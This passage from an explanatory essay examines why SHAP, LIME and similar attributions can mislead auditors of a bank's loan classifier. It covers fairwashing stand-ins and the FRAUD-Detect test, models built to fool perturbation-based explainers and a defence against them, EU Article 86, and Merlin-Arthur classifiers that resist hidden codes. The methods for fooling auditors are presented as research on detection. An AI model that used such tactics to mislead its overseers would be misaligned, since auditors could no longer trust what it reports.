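Adding more inputs doesn't help the regulator. If a model adds up a separate term for each feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature by its term's current value minus that term's baseline value. Replacing a rising income term with a falling one that has the same score leaves every other feature's score unchanged, so the regulator can't use those scores to tell whether the income term rises or falls.

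These two models are contrived, but an attribution can also mislead about a very ordinary curve. Let *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, let the input be *x* = 1, and let the baseline have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The average output is then 0.6*a*, which gives

$$\text{attribution} = (a-1) - 0.6a = 0.4a - 1, \qquad \text{slope} = 2a - 1.$$

At *a* = 1, the attribution is −0.6 and the slope is +1, so someone who lowered *x* because its attribution is negative would make the output worse. The signs disagree whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 2.5. If *a* comes from a standard normal distribution, they disagree about 30% of the time. This is within the 25% to 50% range that Bilodeau and colleagues prove for their version of the example.

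In this example, the score contains enough information to find the correct slope, but people misread it. Anyone who knew the formula could work back from −0.6 to *a* = 1 and then to the slope. The theorem rules out every way of reading the scores, even one that uses the formula, but it applies only to classes of models much richer than a single family of curves.

### Do trained models behave this badly?

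Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. They trained ten networks on each and compared the attributions with the networks' behaviour at twenty sampled inputs. One task was recourse, where a person wants to know how to change a feature to get a better prediction. The other was to detect whether a model responds to spurious features, which it ought to ignore.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing. Gradients and LIME did better than SHAP in some comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover gradients or LIME, and both depend mostly on how the model behaves near the input, which is what the tasks were about.

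For a practical auditor, the experiments are probably more worrying than the theorem, because nobody built these networks to defeat an attribution method. But the experiments cover only two uses, and a method that is poor at predicting the effect of a change can still point to something worth investigating. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held out of training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

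Attribution succeeds here, and an auditor can confirm the result without trusting LIME, by deleting "Posting" from some posts and checking whether the predictions change. The auditor then uses the attribution only to decide what to test, and gets the evidence from querying the model.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from the theorem that an auditor should first decide exactly what it wants to know about the model and then query the model to find out. Repeated queries can then work better than much more complex attribution methods.

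An auditor might ask whether the self-employed applicant would score higher as an employee. One extra query returns 0.6, so she wouldn't. The bank's classifier uses thirty yes-or-no facts, so thirty extra queries are enough to find every fact that would have reversed a refusal if it alone were changed. Checking all changes to at most three facts takes 4,525 queries, and checking every combination takes about a billion.

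Numerical features have too many possible values to check, so the auditor has to sample. It chooses a region, such as incomes up to $5,000 higher and debts up to $5,000 lower, and a threshold, such as the score needed for approval. It draws random points from the region, queries the model on each, and answers yes if any output reaches the threshold. Anyone can verify a yes by querying the model on the point that reached the threshold, but a no could be wrong because the sample may have missed such a point.

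How many queries this takes depends on how abruptly the model can change. Suppose that the auditor rescales the region so that each of the *p* features varies over a range of length 1. Suppose also that changing every feature by at most *h* never moves the output by more than *Lh*, and that the best point in the region beats the threshold by ε. Every point whose features are all within ε/*L* of the best point then reaches the threshold too. If all those points lie inside the region, they fill a share (2ε/*L*)^*p* of it. If the best point is in a corner, the share is only (ε/*L*)^*p*. With ε/*L* = 0.1, the auditor needs this many random queries to have a 95% chance of success:

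| Features that vary | Best point well inside the region | Best point in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29 |
| 3 | 373 | 2,995 |
| 10 | About 29 million | About 30 billion |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their bound assuming that the best point is not at the edge, which is optimistic for loans. If a model's output always rises with income and falls with debt, the best point is the corner with the highest income and the lowest debt. An auditor who knows this only needs to query that corner, but one who samples without knowing it will need far more queries than the bound gives.

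Direct querying works well for questions about one feature or a few, but becomes impractical when many features can vary at once. SHAP has the same problem. With thirty features, its formula involves about a billion subsets, so in practice software estimates the scores from a sample of altered inputs. Both approaches query the model, but they use the answers differently. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of a function, just as a mean is a statistic of a dataset, so it makes sense to settle the question before choosing the explanation. For example, an economist who wanted to know what a typical household earns wouldn't report the mean just because it has attractive mathematical properties.

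Queries also have limits: a query can describe an applicant who could hardly exist, such as someone whose income doubles while her savings and tax payments stay the same, and the auditor has to think of the query first. When a model has thousands of features and the auditor suspects nothing in particular, an attribution may still be a sensible place to start.

### Which models escape the theorem

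The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a rich class contains pairs of models that can't be distinguished by their attributions, but not that the bank's model belongs to such a pair. The output's range also matters. If a score must lie between 0 and 1 and only 5% of the baseline population is outside the region in question, the model's behavior outside the region can shift the average by at most 0.05. An extreme enough attribution would then reveal something about the model's behavior inside the region.

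Feature attributions can reveal exactly how a simple model behaves. For a linear model with weights *w*, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score of feature *j*, if features vary independently, is *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − E[*x*ⱼ]). Dividing the score by the feature's difference from its average gives the weight, which determines how the model responds to any change in that feature. The sign of the score alone does not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the model's output. If the model favours high incomes and an applicant's income is below average, income gets a negative score, even though a higher income would help her.

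The gradient correctly predicts whether the output will rise or fall if the change in the input is small enough. For *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x* at *x* = 1, the slope is +1, and moving *x* by *h* changes the output by *h* + *h*². The output therefore moves in the same direction as *x* for any increase and for any decrease of less than 1. But if *x* falls by 1.5, the output rises by 0.75. More generally, if the slope changes by at most β for each unit of *x*, its sign is reliable for any move smaller than 2/β times the slope's absolute value. An auditor of an opaque model usually doesn't know β, and so can't tell which changes are small enough.

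*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of this difficulty. It starts with the set of models that the auditor considers possible and that agree with the known prediction. An explanation is informative if the models in this set that also agree with the explanation form a strictly less complex set. Complexity is measured by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

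By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, but it becomes informative if the auditor also knows that the slope is limited and doesn't change too fast. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but it becomes informative if the tree has a known maximum depth. These results don't depend on anyone cheating, so they apply equally to a bank's own engineers trying to debug their model.

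One of their results concerns models that add up a separate term for each feature. These models are the standard example of SHAP working well, because it recovers each term's contribution to a prediction exactly. But if each term can be a tree of any depth, the SHAP explanation of one prediction is still uninformative. It gives the value of each term for one applicant, and a deep enough tree could give a very different value for an applicant with a slightly different income.

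The result for deep trees assumes numerical features, so it doesn't apply directly to a classifier that takes thirty yes-or-no facts. That classifier is closer to another case that Günther and colleagues consider, a function that is constant on each cell of a known grid. SHAP is informative in that case, but the proof needs nearly as many sample points as there are cells, which here means about a billion. The regulator does learn something from the SHAP scores, but this result doesn't show that it learns much. Günther and colleagues say that their theory detects whether an explanation carries information but doesn't measure how much.

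They find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single predictions are suitable for auditing or for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. One could object that a local explanation only has to account for one decision and was never meant to describe the rest of the model. They answer that all these methods compute their scores by probing the model at other points, so the scores should reveal something about its behaviour there. This is persuasive for recourse, where the applicant wants to know what would happen if her circumstances changed, but less so for a refusal letter, which has to account for a decision the bank has already made.

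### Newer results on SHAP and on retrained models

A model's SHAP scores can be counterintuitive even when there is a limit on how steep the model can be. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a model with two numerical features that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1, whatever the second feature is. Yet at the input (1, 1), the first feature's SHAP score is 0. The same happens in a version of the model with limited steepness.

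*VARSHAP* (2025) attributes SHAP's failures to its dependence on the model's behaviour far from the input, and replaces SHAP with a score based on the variance of the output near the input. This addresses the weakness that the impossibility proof relies on. But an auditor who uses the new score still has to decide what counts as "near", and could then also query the model directly.

A different problem appears when two features carry almost the same information, such as income and monthly salary deposits. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next a model that relies mostly on deposits. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that under these conditions no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs, and complete, meaning it ranks every pair. The paper stresses that SHAP computes the correct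 Shapley values for each model, and that the problem comes from generalizing from one model. Similarly, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models of different types can agree in their predictions but get different attributions, and can also lead to different advice on what an applicant should change.

Equally accurate models can rely on different features. This matters less to a regulator examining only the classifier a bank actually used, but it matters a great deal if the bank retrains every few months. An applicant who was told to increase her deposits could come back to find that deposits barely affect the new model's predictions, even though it is just as accurate as the old one.

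### Explanations that cover a region

Günther and colleagues also identify explanations that remain informative when the model could be almost anything. Each describes a whole region of inputs. A bank could supply a gradient with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated distance. It could supply the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision, which implies that no smaller change would. Most software, however, searches only for a nearby change and can't guarantee that it is the smallest. Or the bank could supply an anchor, a rule such as "income below $20,000 and at least two missed payments", along with its precision, the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision.

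For trees of any depth, an anchor is informative if its precision is 100% but not if it is 99%, because a deep enough tree can fit any finite set of labels within the remaining 1%. This result reflects how demanding the definition of "informative" is more than the value of anchors. If the bank's classifier refuses 99% of the people a rule covers, anyone who knows the rule can predict refusal for the next such person and be right 99% of the time. The regulator can also test the rule by drawing 299 random applicants whom it covers. If the classifier refuses them all, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such applicants are exceptions.

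## Explanations supplied by a party with something to hide

A refused applicant can't run SHAP on the bank's classifier. She gets whatever explanation the bank chooses to send, and the bank knows she may use it in court. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this an adversarial context, because the parties giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. In a cooperative context, both want the explanation to be as informative as possible. Examples are engineers debugging their own model, or a company developing a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it.

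Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are useful in cooperative contexts but trivial or harmful in adversarial ones. A separate method produces these explanations after the model has made its prediction. Their argument covers explanations of single decisions, including attributions from SHAP or LIME and counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision.

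### Why the provider can choose the explanation

The argument starts from lawmakers' hope that explanations will justify trust in a system and help people contest a decision or get a better one next time. Only a true explanation can do this. If the applicant's letter gives her short residence as the reason for refusal when the real reason was her postcode, she may stay at her address for two more years and be refused again, and she won't think to complain about the postcode.

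A bank that refuses a loan gains nothing from giving the applicant a true explanation that helps her sue. People who deal with each other for years have a reason to explain themselves honestly, because the other person may discover a dishonest explanation and stop trusting them. But a loan refusal is often a single exchange, and the applicant has no way to test what the bank tells her.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason. An explanation method can only report mathematical facts about the model, such as how sharply its output changes near the applicant's data or which changes to her file would reverse the decision. There are many such facts, and no principle for choosing one as the true reason. The bank can therefore report a convenient one without lying, and an investigator generally has no single true reason to compare it with.

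Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, and any one of three changes would have led to an approval: a longer residence, a larger deposit or a different postcode. If the bank's letter mentions only the residence, what it says is true, but the applicant doesn't learn that a different postcode would also have changed the decision.

### How much the explanation can vary

Bordt and colleagues tested how far explanations depend on the provider's choices, such as which explanation method to use. They trained an income classifier on US census data and explained its prediction for one person with four methods. SHAP gave a large score to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest score to capital gains. Bordt and colleagues argue that even if the methods disagree because they measure different things, the provider still decides which thing to measure.

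Even a single method can give many explanations to choose from. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a counterfactual method found more than 100 different explanations for each person.

The provider also chooses the model, and models with similar accuracy can produce different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest had similar accuracy (71% and 74%) and agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. On a breast-cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, while a random forest had none. A provider that wanted to say truthfully that no single factor decided the case could choose the forest.

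The last choice is SHAP's reference data, the population with which each person is compared. In a toy example with two groups, Bordt and colleagues compared the same person first with that person's own group and then with everybody, and almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other. A bank can give group membership a SHAP score of zero by comparing each applicant only with her own group, because membership never varies in that comparison.

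These experiments show that explanations vary, but nobody in them was trying to hide a particular factor, so they don't show how reliably a provider could use the variation to do so. A regulator could also remove most of the choices by prescribing one method, its settings and the reference population, much as accounting rules prescribe how to value stock. Such a standard could stop a bank from picking the method that suits it even if, as Bordt and colleagues say, there is no objective reason to prefer one plausible method to another. The harder problem is that the bank would still choose the model, and the diabetes and credit results show that the choice of model can be enough to change the explanation.

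### What an examiner can check

Suppose an examiner can't see a bank's code but can submit any invented applicant and get back a decision and an explanation. She can check whether the two are consistent. If the bank says that a longer residence would have led to approval, she can resubmit the file with a longer residence and see whether it is approved. This would expose a lie, but it wouldn't reveal that the bank had cited length of residence to avoid mentioning the postcode.

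But an examiner who can query the model can also change the postcode, or any other fact in the file, and see whether the decision changes. She can submit a population she chooses and measure the demographic parity gap. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. They don't claim that queries can settle every legal question about a model.

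With access to the source code and training data, the examiner could rule out crude manipulation of the explanation software, but she still couldn't say which explanation was correct. She would also struggle to object to the bank's choice of model if the model predicted well on new data.

The advice to ignore the provider's explanations is slightly too strong. Suppose that only one combination of five changes would have reversed the refusal. There are 142,506 ways to pick five facts out of thirty, but if the bank names the combination, the examiner can confirm with one query that it reverses the refusal, instead of searching for it. A counterfactual explanation is therefore a certificate. It is useful to an applicant who wants to know how to get approved, but it doesn't help her find out what the bank prefers not to disclose.

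### Stand-ins that look too fair

A provider can also explain its whole classifier by supplying a readable stand-in, such as a short decision tree that imitates it. Fairwashing means supplying a stand-in that looks fairer than the real model. Aïvodji and colleagues found such stand-ins, in the form of rule lists, that agreed closely with the real model.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes FRAUD-Detect, a test for fairwashing. In its scenario, customers who suspect discrimination give an auditor their files and the decisions they received, and the auditor requires the company to supply a stand-in. The auditor must know which group each customer belongs to and be able to query the stand-in, but doesn't need access to the opaque model or data on how the loans turned out.

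A smaller gap in the stand-in doesn't prove manipulation, because honest stand-ins usually understate the gap as well. Let *T* be the share of the model's approvals that the stand-in also approves, and *F* the share of the model's refusals that it approves. If both rates are the same in the two groups, then

$$\Delta_{\text{stand-in}} = (T-F)\,\Delta_{\text{model}}.$$

Suppose an honest stand-in for the bank's classifier has *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1. It approves 58% of group A and 46% of group B, so its gap is 0.12 instead of the classifier's 0.15. The gap would stay the same only if the stand-in imitated the classifier perfectly.

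To shrink the gap further, a fairwashed stand-in has to make different errors in the two groups. It can be harsher than the classifier on group A and more generous to group B without lowering its overall agreement:

| | Honest stand-in | Fairwashed stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| *T* in group A and group B | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.98 |
| *F* in group A and group B | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.20 |
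| Overall agreement with the classifier | 90% | 90% |
| Parity gap | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Divergence between the groups | 0 | 0.18 |

FRAUD-Detect measures how uneven the errors are. For each group it lists four rates, *C* = (*T*, *F*, 1 − *F*, 1 − *T*), and then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$C_{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} C_{A,i}\,\ln\frac{C_{A,i}}{C_{B,i}}.$$

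The auditor concludes that the company has fairwashed its model if the divergence is above a chosen threshold. The auditor would catch the stand-in in the last column with a threshold of 0.1 but not 0.2.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on four types of opaque model, two types of stand-in and three datasets. The divergence rose as the fairwashing became stronger. For decision trees imitating a random forest on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by Florida defendants, halving the stand-in's gap quadrupled the divergence.

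Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the test and looks for the fairest-looking stand-in that will pass. One opaque model trained on COMPAS had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could supply a stand-in with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107. They call the detector robust to such a company, which seems generous, since the company could still hide half of the gap even at the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold further would let the company hide less, but it would also flag more stand-ins that were supplied honestly but have uneven errors.

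An auditor who can run FRAUD-Detect already has every complaining customer's decision and group, and can use them to calculate the opaque model's own gap among those customers without a stand-in. Neither this calculation nor FRAUD-Detect's gives the gap among all applicants, because people who complain are not a random sample. FRAUD-Detect is therefore most useful for showing that a company has tried to mislead the auditor, which matters if the law punishes deception or if the auditor has to rely on the company's other statements. Bordt and colleagues' suggestion to look at the decisions is still good advice for finding out whether the model treats the groups differently.

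### Explanations that the auditor computes

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that the auditor should compute the explanations itself, choosing the method, the settings and the reference data, so that the bank chooses only the model. Bordt and colleagues accept much of this. They say that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and that what matters is who designs and runs them.

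The auditor would need to query the model on large numbers of invented applicants, so a file of past decisions wouldn't be enough. Explaining all 10,000 of last year's decisions with LIME, at 5,000 altered copies each, would take 50 million queries, whereas calculating the parity gap from the same decisions takes none. For SHAP, an auditor that distrusts the bank also has to collect its own reference population. With either method, the bank has to answer the queries with the same model it uses on customers.

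Even then the auditor may get a false picture, because researchers have built models whose attributions look innocent even though their decisions are not. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a defence for methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model with altered copies of an input. They assume that the auditor has its own collection of realistic records, but sees only the model's final decisions and doesn't know what type of model it is. They also assume that the provider doesn't know when the audit is taking place or which explanation method the auditor is using.

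The defence checks whether the model's answer to each altered copy fits its answers to similar real people. It finds the copy's nearest neighbours among the auditor's records and measures the typical distance to those who got the same decision, *d*<sub>same</sub>, and to those who got the other one, *d*<sub>other</sub>. The score is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}.$$

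If an altered copy is at distance 1 from approved applicants and distance 4 from refused ones, approving it gives a score of 0.8 and refusing it gives 0.2. A low score means the model's answer differs from its answers for similar applicants. The auditor compares the distribution of scores for real records with the distribution for altered copies. If the altered copies have much lower scores, the auditor concludes that the model is giving the explanation method misleading answers.

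Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on COMPAS, the German credit data and data about crime in US communities. For each explanation method they had three honest and five deceptive cases. The difference between the two distributions came out as follows, with higher numbers more suspicious:

| | Honest models | Deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

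For SHAP, a wide range of thresholds would catch every deceptive model without a false alarm, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor would have to choose it without seeing these results first.

The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation. It discards altered copies with anomalous answers, generates replacements until it has enough, and then computes the attribution as usual. In one COMPAS test, Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well LIME's ranking of the features matched the features the model used. The match was 0.31 for an honest model, fell to 0.10 for a deceptive one, and returned to 0.31 after the repair.

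These are good results against a fairly easy opponent. The discriminating models in the tests were one-line rules that used a single sensitive feature, and Carmichael and Scheirer didn't consider a provider that deceives only occasionally. They also warn that realistic records can be expensive to collect. They recommend spreading out the queries so that the provider doesn't become suspicious, which would make an audit of millions of queries very slow.

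Other researchers have changed the explanation methods so that the altered copies look more like real people. Carmichael and Scheirer discuss two such methods, Neighborhood SHAP and EMaP, as well as CLIME, a version of LIME in which an expert writes rules for which copies to allow. CLIME requires discrete data, which would suit the bank's yes-or-no facts.

Carmichael and Scheirer suggest that an auditor who distrusts attributions altogether could still use their detector to identify misbehaving models. This is probably the best argument for running LIME or SHAP in a dispute. The attribution may not establish why the bank refused an applicant, but strange outputs from the bank's model on the method's queries are evidence about the bank's honesty.

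### What EU law now requires

Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft of the EU's AI Act that required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but gave the people affected no right to an explanation. The final Act includes one, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86* (version of 27 July 2026). A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision rests on a high-risk system of a type that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a loan applicant would ask the bank, not its vendor.

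It is not entirely clear whether she can use this right yet. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 except for certain parts, and Article 86 is not among the parts that start later. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the main duties for high-risk systems will apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank might argue that Article 86 doesn't bind it before then.

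Article 86 leaves the bank much of the freedom that worried Bordt and colleagues. It doesn't specify an explanation method or which of several true explanations the bank must give, and it gives the applicant no way to check the answer. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If courts agree, a letter that mentions the applicant's residence but not her postcode might not be enough.

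The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI gives regulators stronger powers over some systems. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. Companies that give it misleading information face fines. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. They don't cover a bank's loan classifier made of decision trees.

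## Selected features as evidence, tested by an adversary

A bank that writes its refusal letters after the decision can choose what goes into them. It would have less freedom if the explanation were part of the decision. In one such design, a program called the selector reads the whole loan application and passes a few facts to a second program, the classifier, which decides from those facts alone. A letter listing those facts would then include everything the classifier received. But the selector's choice of facts can also convey information to the classifier about the rest of the application.

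*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes, so neither distinguishes a boat picture from an island picture. But the selector can show a patch of sea whenever the picture contains a boat, and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. The classifier learns to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and it is always right. An auditor who looked only at the accuracy and the selected patches would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises boats by the water around them, when in fact the selector recognises the object and signals the class through its choice of patch.

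Such a code can arise without anyone planning it, because training the two programs together for accuracy rewards any code that works. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) describes a digit classifier from earlier work whose selector showed a single pixel of each image with no loss of accuracy, because the pixel's position indicated the digit. A bank could also use a code deliberately. Its selector might show "has a telephone number" for applicants from group A and "has an email address" for everyone else. Both facts are true of nearly all applicants and look harmless in a letter, but the classifier could use them to treat the two groups differently.

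### When a selection gives away the label

If boats and islands are equally common, a picture that contains sea has a 50% chance of showing a boat. Once someone knows that the selector chose to show the sea, the chance is 100%. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this label leakage. Let *x* be the input, *y* its label and *S* the set of features shown. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it might make,

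$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S).$$

Knowing who made the selection must not change the odds. Feature leakage is the same problem for the hidden features, where knowing that the selector chose *S* changes the odds on their values.

They give a tiny example in which a selector leaks everything. The input is two independent facts, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum.

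| Input | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | First fact is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | Second fact is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second fact is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

A classifier that uses this table is always right, although it receives only three of the eight values. Without the code, the label would be equally likely to be 1 or 2 given that the first fact is 1.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage of either sort exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. The selector in the table breaks this rule because it shows the first fact for the input (1, 1) but not for (1, 0), so its choice depends on a value it hides. An auditor who can query a selector can look for such violations. If the selector makes no random choices, the auditor can prove a violation by finding two files that agree on every fact shown for the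 first, but for which the selector shows different sets of facts. Proving that no such pair exists is much harder.

A selector can also obey the rule by design. In sequential unmasking without reversion, the selector starts with every feature hidden. In each round, it uses only the features it has already revealed to decide whether to stop and, if not, which feature to reveal next. It can't hide a feature again after revealing it. Since the selector has access to a feature only after revealing it, the features that stay hidden can't influence the selection.

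This works well for a developer who wants to avoid an accidental code. It helps a regulator less, because a bank that wants to leak has the applicant's whole file and could use it to choose even the first fact. The regulator could enforce the rule on test applicants by keeping their files and releasing one fact at a time on request, but it can't do that for the bank's real customers.

A selector can also mislead by leaving out evidence for the other side. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) studied attribution methods that explain one class, as SHAP and LIME do. They proved that if such a method uses the true label, its top-scoring features can predict that label better than the full input does. They imagine a hospital patient whose discharge summary includes the note "denies chest pain" and whose chance of readmission is 55%. If the explanation omits the word "denies",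 the chance may appear to be 80%. Explaining the model's own prediction instead of the true label prevents this on average, but it can still make the prediction look more certain than it is.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues deal with codes by letting an adversary select features too. They build on the Merlin-Arthur protocol, an interactive proof in which a powerful Merlin tries to convince a limited Arthur, and add an adversary called Morgana. Arthur is the classifier. Merlin and Morgana each show Arthur part of the same input, Merlin to get the right answer and Morgana to get a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them selected the part and may answer "don't know".

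Completeness is how often Arthur answers correctly when given Merlin's selection. Soundness is how often he avoids a wrong answer when given Morgana's, so "don't know" counts toward soundness but not completeness.

Morgana breaks the boat code by selecting the sky when the picture shows a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to learn to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin's code then stops working, so Merlin does better by showing the boat itself. Morgana can't exploit that, because a picture of an island contains no boat.

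The training procedure repeats the following steps over the data:

1. Merlin and Morgana each choose a limited number of pixels from an image. In the published algorithm both also receive the correct label.
2. Arthur answers on each selection with a probability for every class and for "don't know", and then adjusts to reduce its combined loss.
3. If Merlin and Morgana are neural networks, they adjust as well. They can instead be search procedures that look for the best pixels afresh in each image.
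4. Arthur also practises on whole images.

If *A*<sub>c</sub> is the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class and *A*<sub>0</sub> the probability of "don't know", the losses are

$$L_{\text{Merlin}} = -\ln A_c, \qquad L_{\text{Morgana}} = -\ln (A_0 + A_c),$$

$$L_{\text{Arthur}} = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}}.$$

The first loss is computed on Merlin's selection and the second on Morgana's. Merlin aims to minimize the first, and Morgana aims to maximize the second. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much Arthur's training objective emphasizes not being fooled.

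These formulas show how large γ must be for Arthur to stop relying on the code. Suppose Merlin is still using it and boats and islands are equally common. A patch of sky then comes either from Merlin with an island or from Morgana with a boat. If Arthur gives "island" a probability of *p*, its loss is proportional to −(1 − γ) ln *p* − γ ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 1 − γ. With γ = 0, Arthur gives "island" a probability of 100%, so the code still works. With γ = 0.75, Arthur gives "island" only 25% and can put the rest on "don't know". Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 whenever they wanted good soundness.

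Arthur also has to judge each selection by itself, because a code can survive a debate, in which he sees both sides' evidence before answering. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which each input is a pair of neighbouring numbers, such as (3, 4) or (3, 2), and every number occurs equally often in both classes. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur assumes that the hidden number is the larger of the two possible neighbours. If Merlin shows the 3 from (3, 4), Arthur correctly guesses 4. In a debate, Morgana can't mislead Arthur, since she can only repeat Merlin's number or show the other one, which reveals the whole pair. But if Arthur has to answer on Morgana's selection alone, she can show the 3 from (3, 2), and Arthur will wrongly guess (3, 4).

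### What completeness and soundness guarantee

The guarantee concerns the precision of a feature. Take a feature from one input, find all the inputs that contain it, and count the share that belong to the same class as the first. In the boat example, a patch of sea has a precision of 0.5 and a boat has a precision of 1. The average precision of Merlin's selections is

$$\text{Pr}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Bigl[P_x\bigl(c(x)=c(y)\ \big|\ x \text{ contains } M(y)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

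where *x* and *y* are random inputs, *c* gives an input's class and *M*(*y*) is what Merlin selects from *y*. The definition ignores the fact that Merlin chose the feature, so a code can't raise it. High precision also leaves little room for label leakage, because if a feature nearly settles the label by itself, knowing who selected it can't add much.

Precision is hard to measure directly. A piece of a photograph large enough to show a boat will probably never recur exactly, so there are no other inputs containing it to count. Completeness and soundness are easy to measure on test data, and Wäldchen and colleagues prove that these two measures imply something about precision.

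Their simpler theorem assumes that Morgana is perfect. Fix Merlin's strategy and let ε<sub>M</sub> be the share of inputs on which even the best possible Arthur fails, either because Merlin can't get the right answer or because Morgana can get a wrong one:

$$\varepsilon_M = \min_{A}\ \max_{\text{Morgana}}\ P(\text{Arthur fails}).$$

Then there is a set containing at least 1 − ε<sub>M</sub> of the data on which every feature that Merlin selects has a precision of 1.

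To prove it, take the best Arthur and discard the inputs on which it fails. Suppose Merlin selects a feature from one of the remaining boat pictures, and a remaining island picture contains the same feature. Arthur must answer "boat" when shown that feature, since Merlin succeeds on the boat picture. But then Morgana could fool Arthur by selecting the feature from the island picture, so the island picture would already have been discarded.

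A perfect Morgana is realistic when the input is small. If the loan selector may show at most three of the applicant's thirty facts, it has 4,525 possible selections for each applicant, and a regulator that can run Arthur can try them all. The bank's Arthur may not be the best possible, but that would only raise its failure rate above ε<sub>M</sub>, so the regulator can safely use the rate it measures.

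### Fish and fruit

The theorem lets the auditor discard a small part of the data, which matters more than it seems to. Wäldchen and colleagues show why with a dataset of 14 images, seven in each class. The images contain six different fish and six different fruits.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Six images | One fish each | One fruit each |
| One image | All six fruits | All six fish |

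Merlin shows a fish for class 1 and a fruit for class 2 where possible, and Arthur answers accordingly. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7. Yet each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one image of each class. Every feature Merlin uses therefore has a precision of 0.5, which is useless when the two classes are equally common. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, and the features would still be useless.

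The code works because the fish are spread over many images in one class and crowded into a single image in the other. Morgana can find a misleading fish only in the crowded image. Wäldchen and colleagues call this quirk asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ. Let *F* be a set of features, *F*\* the inputs that contain at least one of them, and *P*<sub>l</sub> the probability among inputs of class *l*, with −*l* the other class. Then

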